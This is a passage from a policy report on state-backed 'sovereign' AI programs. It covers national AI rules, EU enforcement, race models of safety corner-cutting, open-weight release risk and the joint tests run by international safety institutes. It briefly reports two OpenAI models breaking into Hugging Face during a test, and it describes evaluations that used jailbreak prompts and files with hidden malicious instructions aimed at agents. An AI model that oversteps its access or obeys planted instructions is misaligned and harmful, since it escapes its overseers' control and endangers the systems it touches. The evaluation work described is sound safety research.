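
| Country | Model program | Areas covered (of 4) | Binding provisions |
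|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | National contest, frontier program | 4 | 8 |
| Japan | Several large models | 4 | None |
| India | 20 supported proposals | 4 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon, K2-Think | 3 | 2, both from a Dubai financial zone |
| Switzerland | Apertus | 1 | None |
| Australia | None of comparable size | 4 | Some, all for particular sectors |
| Kenya | None of comparable size | 4 | None |
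| Peru | None of comparable size | 1 | Some, in criminal law |
| South Africa | None of comparable size | 0 | None |

The two groups look much alike. Each includes countries that cover all four areas and countries that cover hardly any, and binding law is uncommon in both. The two jurisdictions with the most binding provisions show no clear pattern either. The EU, with 26, helps fund several model projects, while Brazil, with 18, has only a small model effort.

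This comparison can prove very little. Nine countries are too few for statistics, and they differ in wealth, legal tradition and much else. The number of provisions measures how much a government has written, which is a poor guide to how strict it is. Schwab and colleagues chose their sample by hand and based their four areas partly on EU law, so the EU was likely to score well. The table does show that governments can end up with very different rules without paying for a model.

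One pattern in the paper supports the claim. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted the most demanding bills in the sample outside the EU, while countries with stronger AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules. Perhaps governments become more cautious about regulation once they have developers to protect. But none of the four bills has passed, and a strict bill is easier to draft than to enact. Chile also has both a strict bill and a model of its own, through the Latam-GPT project it leads. The paper leaves the question open.

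Older institutions better explain many of the differences. Almost four in five of the 144 public bodies that the team found working on general-purpose AI existed before they began that work. Brazil's binding rules came through its courts, electoral authority and criminal law. Israel's money-laundering authority tells banks to report suspected fraud that uses AI-generated content, and Britain's binding provisions are in laws on online safety and crime. None of these rules depends on whether a ministry is also paying for a language model.

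Rules could also split over government purchasing, since a state that wanted to shelter its own developer could require its agencies to buy domestic AI. Schwab and colleagues found no such requirement in the documents they sampled, although their search did not cover subsidies or defense contracts.

### When the state both funds and regulates a developer

Looking at how particular governments made their rules would test the claim more directly. A ministry that pays for a model wants it to succeed, and strict safety rules can delay its release or raise its cost. If the ministry has a say in those rules, it could ask for a higher threshold, a later deadline or an exemption. Other governments might then do the same so that their own developers don't face stricter rules.

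France provides the best-known example. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the EU AI Act, France, Germany and Italy sent the other member states a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Mistral, founded that spring, was lobbying against strict rules for these models, and France's state investment bank already held shares in it. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising the company. After negotiators agreed on binding rules anyway, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

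The French government tried to weaken the EU AI Act to benefit Mistral, a developer it backed, but it lost on the main point. The final Act imposes binding duties on model developers, and Mistral later signed the EU code. Public money may not have influenced France's position much, because the state's stake was small and the government would probably have defended a promising French company without owning any of it. Germany also had a startup of its own to consider, Aleph Alpha.

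The later EU delays are weaker evidence. Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) attributes the AI Act's stalled rollout to heavy lobbying by industry and member states, while the EU was adopting a strategy to promote AI. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026), the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 in spring 2026 to support a postponement, partly to leave time for guidance and technical standards. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028.

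That delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models. Yicai's *EU AI oversight enters its enforcement phase* (2026, in Chinese) reports that the Commission gained its powers over model developers on August 2, 2026, as planned. If member states had mainly wanted to protect Mistral, they would have tried hardest to postpone these rules. Mistral does still lobby, and the proposals it gave the Commission in April included visa reform, easier access to public contracts and online portals for compliance, according to techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026). Those requests would help a European developer without weakening anyone's safety duties.

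In South Korea the two roles are closer together, because the science ministry both runs the national model contest and administers the country's AI Basic Act. The Act became law in January 2025, five months before the contest began, so the contest can't have caused it. But a decree set the threshold for the strictest duties in January 2026, the same month the ministry eliminated the first two teams.

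South Korea's decree sets its compute threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. To fall under the safety duties, a model must pass that threshold, be state of the art and pose a risk of serious harm. In the EU, passing the lower threshold is usually enough. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall outside South Korea's duties, but would normally have to meet the EU's if its developer offered it in the EU.

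This gap could soon matter because the teams left in the contest have enough chips to pass the EU's threshold but not South Korea's. The planned frontier program could pass both, but a developer that had only caught up with the best Chinese open models could still argue that its model was not state of the art. The ministry would have to judge that argument while planning to take a stake in the developer.

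South Korea's 10^26 threshold looks more like a generally light rule than an attempt to protect national champions, though the effect on a Korean developer is the same. California uses the same number, and the Korean threshold exempts foreign and domestic models alike.

The grace period is also poor evidence that South Korea is protecting its own model. The Act took effect in January 2026, but the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to prepare. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $22,000), so the delay probably changes little for a company the size of SK Telecom. The EU gave model developers a similar year between the start of their duties in August 2025 and the start of enforcement in August 2026, and that applied to American companies as much as to Mistral.

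A better test will come when the South Korean ministry has to enforce the Act against a team it has funded. Schwab and colleagues found that the Act and its decree contain no system for reporting serious incidents. When they finished their paper, the government was consulting on a notice for operators of high-performance AI that might close part of this gap. An exemption in that notice for developers in the state program would be much stronger evidence of split rules than anything in the current law.

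A government body can fund AI developers and still enforce strict rules. The European Commission both funds model projects and enforces the AI Act, and the EU has the strictest binding rules in the sample. One difference is that the EU's model rules apply to many large foreign companies, while the projects it funds are small. A ministry with trillions of won invested in one developer is under more pressure. It could reduce the conflict of interest by letting another body decide whether the model meets the legal threshold and whether it has passed its tests.

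### Do EU rules shape models everywhere?

Different national rules would matter less if developers followed the strictest ones everywhere. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when the strict rules are the EU's. It can happen because other governments copy the law, or because companies find it cheaper to make one product for every market. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought large American companies with high-risk systems were particularly likely to make one product for every market.

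Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru's laws and says only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025) argues that the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different approaches and learn from one another. The mapping fits that description. Several governments have borrowed the EU's idea of high-risk systems, but none in the sample has adopted its category of general-purpose AI models by name.

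People disagree more about what companies will do. Schwab and colleagues summarize an argument by Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, that companies can comply with AI rules one market at a time. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe, which costs little compared with building the model. The EU's privacy law, by contrast, led many companies to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and after that they had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. Christoph allows an exception for the most advanced models, where European rules might eventually require changes to the model itself.

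M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, whose argument the mapping also covers, considers that exception the important case. The safety measures in the EU code apply to the model, not to each product built on it. Making a separate model for every market would be very expensive, so a company that signs the code will in practice follow it worldwide.

Both arguments are right about some duties. A developer can send a risk report to Brussels and publish nothing elsewhere. It can run a stricter filter for European users, or keep a hosted model out of Europe altogether, as OpenAI did in June when it limited a new model to the United States. But if a company removes dangerous biology texts from its training data to satisfy the EU, it is unlikely to pay for a second training run that includes them. Test results also carry over, because a company that discovers a dangerous ability while preparing a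 European report still knows about it when operating in other countries.

The argument that EU rules have a worldwide effect is stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can confine downloaded weights to one region. Most sovereign models are open, but few, if any, were trained with enough compute to fall under the EU's heavier safety duties. For now, the EU affects them mostly through its data and copyright rules, as it did the Swiss model Apertus. According to an expert who reviewed the mapping, Switzerland has few rules of its own because it relies on the reach of EU rules.

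In *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (February 2026), Christoph suggests that a standard reporting format could bring countries' rules closer together. The AI Office would ask every developer for a summary in the same format, stating which version it tested, how much access the testers had, which methods they used and which dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether those tests were good enough without repeating them, so countries could use the same evidence even if they kept different standards.

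Christoph expects this to work best in countries that import their AI. Governments with industrial ambitions may prefer their own testing systems, even at a higher cost, to build local expertise. Sovereign programs could plausibly split the rules this way without anyone trying to weaken them. A Korean safety test can catch problems that a European one misses, but if its results are in a format that only Korean officials use, a developer has to do the work twice and nobody else learns much from it.

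The reach of EU rules also depends on enforcement. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

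The AI Office has started to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November. These inquiries are still far short of forcing a large American company to change a model it wants to sell.

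### Should middle powers govern deployment instead?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks most countries should stop trying to influence how frontier models are built. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he urges people who work on AI safety in middle powers to focus on how their own countries use AI and protect themselves from it.

Leicht accepts that the safety chapter of the EU code is an effective tool, but doubts that the EU could enforce it once it became a real burden. An American developer could ask its government for help, and Washington could threaten to retaliate. EU privacy law spread while officials were working out the details and few politicians were watching, whereas AI is now a major political issue. Some people reply that the Act only sets conditions for selling in Europe. Leicht answers that if a company has to change how it develops a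 model to enter a vital market, the rule in effect regulates development.

Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm, because it makes AI safety look like a European scheme to control American companies, which weakens its supporters in the United States. At home, a government has to use scarce influence on a global cause. Leicht would rather middle powers prepare for AI-enabled crime and terrorism, and for workers losing their income to foreign AI companies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the related economic argument that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

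Schwab and colleagues reply that middle powers have mostly done what Leicht recommends, with rules that apply largely to government purchasing, public services, online platforms and banks. They regard this as a reasonable choice rather than a failed attempt to regulate models, but they also argue that rules on use can't replace rules on development. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, and the images can then appear wherever people have access to the model. Schwab and colleagues think governments could start at home, without waiting for an international treaty, by giving their testing bodies the power to act on results.

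The disagreement depends on which harms a country is trying to prevent. Rules on use work well for a bank that relies on a faulty model, because a regulator already supervises the bank. They do much less to stop someone who downloads a model to help plan an attack and acts without oversight. Leicht proposes strengthening defenses, which is sensible whatever the EU does. But some dangers are much harder to defend against than others, and a country that can also stop a dangerous model from being released has little reason to rely on defense alone.

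Leicht's prediction about Europe has become a little weaker since January, because the Commission began enforcing the model rules on time. A dispute in which the American government sides with a developer will be the harder test.

Leicht's argument is much weaker for a country that pays for its own models. It rests on the difficulty of controlling foreign companies, but the South Korean government can regulate LG or SK Telecom without any influence in Washington. It could require the teams in its contest to test for weapons-related abilities before they publish their weights, and no foreign government would have grounds to object. Sovereign programs give middle powers a direct say over how some capable models are developed, which most of them never had before. In the mapping, only the EU and, on a generous reading, South Korea have used that power to require evaluation by law.

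## Do more state-backed developers make an unsafe race more likely?

A government that pays for a model can order its developer to be careful or press it to hurry. Each new state-backed developer might therefore push the others to cut corners to stay ahead. This is less of a concern while the newcomers remain far behind, because in the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, the danger depends on how close the top two developers are. Open-weight releases are a separate problem, since a released model can do harm even if its developer doesn't win the race.

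### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

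A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It has to compare two payoffs:

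value of undercutting the leader ≈ s − Δ

value of letting the leader win = s × (1 − e)

A trailing developer gains by undercutting the leader's safety level s when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader would therefore lose the race if it chose more safety than Δ/e. Choosing less would only make a disaster more likely, because the leader already wins at Δ/e. So it chooses Δ/e if its lead Δ is smaller than e, and full safety if its lead is at least e, which matches the rule in the paper.

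With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If the teams disliked each other half as much (e = 0.5), the leader could raise its safety to 0.4, and the risk would fall to 60 percent.

To find the average risk, suppose chance sets each team's capability, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The n teams then divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the expected lead is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, and

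expected risk = 1 − 1/(n + 1).

That gives 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five. The paper's general formula gives the same results. These percentages describe an imaginary race in which cutting corners helps a team as much as skill does. If capability varies more widely between teams, the risk is lower.

### Adding a team that is far behind

The averages are weaker evidence against sovereign AI programs than they seem. Every extra team raises the average risk, but this result rests on the assumption that a newcomer is as likely as any other team to take the lead. A third team with a random capability would rank in the top two 67 percent of the time, while a new national program today would have a lower chance.

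The table shows what happens in three particular races with e = 1.

| Capabilities of the teams | Lead | Risk if capabilities are public | Risk if they are private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.2 | 80% | 55% |
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.9, 0.85 and 0.7 | 0.05 | 95% | 70% |

If capabilities are public, the weak newcomer in the second race changes nothing, because the leader's score is 0.7 and the newcomer could reach only 0.1 even if it dropped every precaution. The strong newcomer in the third race cuts the lead to 0.05, so the leader gives up nearly all its safety to stay ahead.

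The result is different if each team knows only its own capability and the number of rivals. A team with capability x then chooses

safety = x ÷ (en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, this is simply x/n. The strongest team in the table chooses a safety level of 0.45 against one rival and 0.3 against two. It can't see whether the second rival is any good, so a hopeless newcomer does as much damage as a strong one.

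Secrecy doesn't always make the race more dangerous. With e = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average risks are the same as in the public case, 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the risk for two teams is 33 percent under secrecy and 42 percent in public. If they range from 0 to 1 but e is 0.5, the public race is safer, with a risk of 42 percent compared with 56 percent under secrecy. Extra teams can lower the risk under secrecy when skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

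A sovereign AI program that is far behind is less dangerous if its rivals can see that it is behind. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the United States overestimated the Soviet Union's long-range missile program. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed its country was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A ministry that exaggerates its national model's abilities could alarm a rival in the same way, although anyone can check the claim if the model is available to download.

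### What the model leaves out

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a better score only improves a team's odds. They find that public information makes the race safer than private information does, except when a small lead almost guarantees a win.

Because the outcome depends partly on luck, even a distant team has some effect on the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a contest in which reaching a milestone a year earlier multiplies a company's odds of winning the commercial prize by 2.5. By that formula, a third company two years behind two evenly matched leaders would have about an 8 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if it were level with them. It would put a little pressure on the leaders, but much less than a close competitor would.

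In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two equal competitors to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and fitted the model to it, so the direction of the change is more informative than the numbers. The added companies here also have as much computing power as the existing ones, which no sovereign program has.

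Another simplification, which matters more for state-backed developers, is that Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety. In the public race with e = 1, the second team takes no precautions, but this does no harm because it never finishes its AI. In practice, a national model that finishes tenth could still help someone attack a hospital network. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser's safety counts, and find that the more it counts, the more dangerous the race becomes. This is partly because each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness.

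The model also assumes that every team wants to win, whereas many governments mainly want an AI system that works in their language or keeps their data at home. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe) finds that a state that is behind usually avoids deploying a risky technology if the state is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader. A capable and very hostile state is more willing to cut corners on safety. Most sovereign programs belong in the safer group, because countries such as South Korea and Switzerland would not regard an American success as a disaster. But most of these models have only two players, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real race may also involve private companies and smaller sovereign states.

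There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback at the end.

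The experiment did not support the researchers' original hypotheses. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were much more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Unlike an AI disaster, a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment is modest evidence that close rivals copy each other's recklessness, but little evidence of how a country that is years behind would act.

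A public developer could also make a race safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, more companies make the race riskier, but "cautious public entry" can help in some circumstances. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a government project that put safety first could encourage private competitors to be more careful, and compares this to Switzerland's approach. The Swiss team is careful, but private companies have little reason to respond to a competitor with almost no chance of beating them. A public project would probably need to be near the frontier to have this effect.

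### Frazier's argument about national security

Sovereign programs could also make a race more likely by changing how governments think about AI, even if none of their models gets near the frontier. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control part of a country's AI stack, from strong sovereignty, in which every part is domestic. Frazier expects countries to move from weak to strong because politicians will increasingly treat any dependence on foreigners as a threat to national security.

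Frazier argues that once a government sees AI mainly as a source of state power, it will concentrate development in a few approved institutions with security clearances. The cost of chips and data centers favors the same institutions, since large state-backed groups with military ties can best afford them. Military projects then get most of the money and attention, and research that scientists once shared across borders stays inside national laboratories. Other governments become more defensive in response. Countries then cooperate less and create the hostile competition that each of them feared.

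*AI Sovereignty* (2026) also warns that pursuing national control could lead to an arms race, though it predicts that some countries will rely on their allies' AI instead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar cycle between the United States and China, in which both governments endorse "responsible AI" but put off concrete limits because they fear falling behind. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research and for the public to debate the risks. The last two works are mostly about the great powers, which would be competing whether or not India and Switzerland had their own models.

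Frazier's best example from a middle power is the Paris summit of February 2025. The earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had focused on safety and shared rules, but French officials devoted much of theirs to promoting Mistral and attracting investors. Having a national champion gave France a reason to shift the focus away from safety. France might have wanted a more commercial summit anyway, but this is the kind of effect Frazier predicts, and it didn't require Mistral to be a frontier developer.

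There is also some evidence that sovereign AI is becoming more military. In December 2026 Britain's AI minister announced the first two winners of a scheme that backs British AI companies. The Ministry of Defence was one of the three departments behind the announcement, and the title of the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) mentions defense before cost savings. But Britain also runs one of the leading AI safety institutes, so a government can pursue military AI and international safety work at the same time.

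Other parts of the argument have held up less well. Frazier feared that open-source AI would falter as governments came to treat AI as a security matter, but most sovereign models have open weights. Strong sovereignty also remains rare, because most infrastructure and model projects still have foreign partners. Sovereign programs can also be a result of other governments' security measures rather than their cause. The United States acted first, treating two models as a security matter in its June 2026 order, and South Korea responded with its own cybersecurity model. Frazier recognizes this pattern and criticizes earlier American limits on chip exports for pushing other countries toward self-reliance.

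### Two replies

One reply to Frazier is that most sovereign models are too far behind to matter in a race. This is a good answer to the claim that the programs speed up the leading companies, but not to the claim about cooperation, because a ministry can make its AI work secret or lose interest in a safety agreement even if its model is poor. CNAS also sees fear of being cut off as a reason for the rise in models built from scratch, and that fear is the kind of defensive thinking that worries Frazier.

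The other reply is that a country with its own AI has less to fear from foreign pressure. Stanford FSI describes sovereignty as a source of resilience and, increasingly, as a possible deterrent against being cut off. A country that can manage without a rival's products would find that rival's victory less alarming, which in the race model means a lower e and so a safer race.

This second reply conflicts with the first. The leader responds to the enmity of its closest competitor, so if a distant country's entry doesn't make the race worse, making that country less fearful won't calm it. Greater security could still help outside the race, since a government that doesn't expect to be cut off may be more willing to discuss shared limits. There is little evidence yet on whether this happens.

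The effect may also depend on whether middle powers develop AI separately or together. A Stanford FSI memo considers a "third stack", a set of open models and varied hardware that several countries would support together as an alternative to American and Chinese technology. It would give them more independence than separate national projects, but the memo warns that Washington could see it as a challenge to US security. A joint effort could therefore increase fear in the United States even if it reduced fear among its members.

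### Open weights that nobody can recall

A developer far behind the leaders can cause harm most directly by publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes that such a release is irreversible.

The harm a model release adds, which researchers call its marginal risk, depends on what people can already get without it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a release with what is already available.

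American and Chinese developers have already set that baseline high. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that the best open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. A sovereign model with the same knowledge would have given an attacker little new information.

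The baseline rose again in July 2026, when Moonshot presented Kimi K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company planned to publish the model's full weights within ten days. Most sovereign models are adapted from open models that are older and much smaller than Kimi K3, so today's sovereign releases probably add almost nothing to the general abilities attackers can already get by downloading models from American and Chinese companies.

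One possible exception is Kazakhstan's AlemLLM. If its Chinese base model was private, the Kazakh program released capabilities that the original supplier had withheld. AlemLLM dates from 2025 and probably offers attackers nothing they can't find elsewhere, but a similar release built on a stronger private model could give them new capabilities.

Specialized models are a more serious exception, particularly in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company wants to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The week before Moonshot introduced the model, the Chinese government had proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malware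 and finding software vulnerabilities.

South Korea, by contrast, is training its sovereign models specifically on security data. If it published the weights, it could give attackers abilities that Moonshot deliberately left out. The ministry has good reason to build a defensive tool, which would be valuable to Korean hospitals and banks, but it could keep the weights private and offer the model through a hosted service to organizations it has vetted.

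Using marginal risk to decide on releases also has a weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small increases can add up. If ten developers in a row each published a model that raised the risk by 3 percent over the one before, each could call its own contribution minor, but together they would raise the risk by 34 percent. More state-backed developers mean more such decisions. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's would show the total increase.

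A comparison made on release day can also become outdated as people fine-tune the model, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes setting triggers in advance for repeating it. Released weights can't be recalled, but a new test can show hospitals and network operators what attackers can now do, and inform the decision on the next model.

Openness might slow a race. In Gan's model, companies that published all their findings about capabilities at once would slow to the pace they would choose together, because nobody could get ahead. This would require the leading companies to take part and hold nothing back. A Swiss or Indian developer that publishes everything it knows can't slow the race this way, because the leaders already know most of it.

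### What would turn a distant program into a racing one

A state-backed program would affect the race once the leaders had to treat it as a serious contender. The obvious way to become one is to get more computing power, and South Korea's frontier program will have much more than the country's current teams. Buying a model from a foreign developer is quicker, as Saudi Arabia showed with MiniMax. But a buyer usually gets a model its supplier has already built, so it is unlikely to overtake the supplier unless it can also improve the model on its own.

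The leaders could also bring a distant program into the race by slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development at the frontier so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies deciding whether to slow down. In the cautious outcome, the leader advances to a certain point and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The trailing company continues at full speed throughout.

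Suppose the leading companies agreed to work at half speed, and a state-backed developer two years behind them worked at the leaders' original speed. It would catch up in four years. Most sovereign programs are much slower than that, so they would take longer or never catch up. But the agreement would become harder to keep as a state-backed developer got closer, so the leaders would have a reason to include its government from the start.

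Secrecy would make an unsafe race more likely. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest capabilities, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. Rivals might see a state-backed developer as a competitor well before it was one if it moved its work into a defense ministry and stopped publishing test results.

The sponsor's aims also matter. A ministry that wants an affordable model for schools and tax offices can accept being third or tenth. If it came to believe that the first country to build a much more powerful AI would dominate the others, it would have a reason to trade safety for speed. In the race model, its e would rise while its distance from the leader was shrinking.

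South Korea is the closest to meeting these conditions. Its government has the money, an industry that can use it and a recent fear of being cut off. But officials now aim to match China's best open models rather than beat the American leaders. They have also published their teams' test scores, though only after one team complained. If South Korea decided to aim for the lead or keep the frontier program's results secret, that would be an early sign that it had begun to race.

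## Do the programs give more countries a say in safety standards?

National models have so far given countries little say in AI safety standards. Most governments with influence gained it through a safety institute, a summit or diplomacy, and several that pay for large models take almost no part in the technical work. The best evidence to the contrary comes from Japan, where the institute that built a national model also supplied questions for an international safety test.

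A government needs people and computers, as well as a seat at the meeting, to contribute. Even a useful contribution may have no effect on the final standard.

### Who has a seat

The most technical forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

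The summits are far larger. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 endorsers of the February 2026 declaration: 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. Vikaspedia, an Indian government portal, gives a total of 91. The United States, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration, which has no enforceable commitments. Its section on secure AI recognizes the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

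Geneva will host the next summit on June 21 and 22, 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the one after that, in 2028.

Every country has a seat at the UN. One General Assembly resolution created both a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's yearly report. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the UN plans another session in New York in 2027. The panel's 40 members come from every region but don't represent their governments. More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*.

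The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding treaty among these. It had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026, when Albania signed (Council of Europe, 2026), and the EU had ratified it a month earlier. But countries have more influence over a treaty while it is still being written. Schwab and colleagues count eleven non-member states in the negotiations. Five were Latin American, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was finished.

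*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) names the five Latin American states as Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. None of them had signed the treaty by July 2025. They had a say in its text without being bound by it, which was still more influence than India had.

### How the joint tests worked

The network's members have published three joint tests of AI models. For the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. Singapore's institute says the members knew two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for current models, but mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together.

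In the second test, in February 2025, the institutes checked whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part, which Singapore led. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They translated all or some of them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

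Singapore then used its own testing software, Moonshot, to run the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model rated each answer as acceptable or not. People who knew the language checked the ratings and overrode any they disagreed with.

On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but their results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of their English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, they did worse in English than in some other languages.

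The AI judge was less reliable than these averages suggest. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15.0 percent of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. A tester who relied on it alone would therefore have overestimated how safe the models were.

Local reviewers also caught problems with the prompts. Canada's team pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't test respect for copyright in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016.

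The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and one on cybersecurity, led by Britain. The Singapore-led part gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Hindi, which the second test had left out. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing hidden malicious instructions.

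The agents passed an average of about 46 and 23 percent of these tasks. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly, so the pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. The AI judges disagreed with people in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

All these results are provisional because the main tests mostly used a single run and few reviewers. The institutes were more interested in learning how to test than in ranking models or languages.

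### Who did the work

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to count what each institute did in the three tests. The table shows those counts alongside the main national model programs. An institute counts as a leader if it led any part of a test. The report on the first test names only its three leaders, so other members may have done work that nobody recorded.

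| Member | National model program | Tests led | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | SEA-LION | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | No single national model | 3 | 3 |
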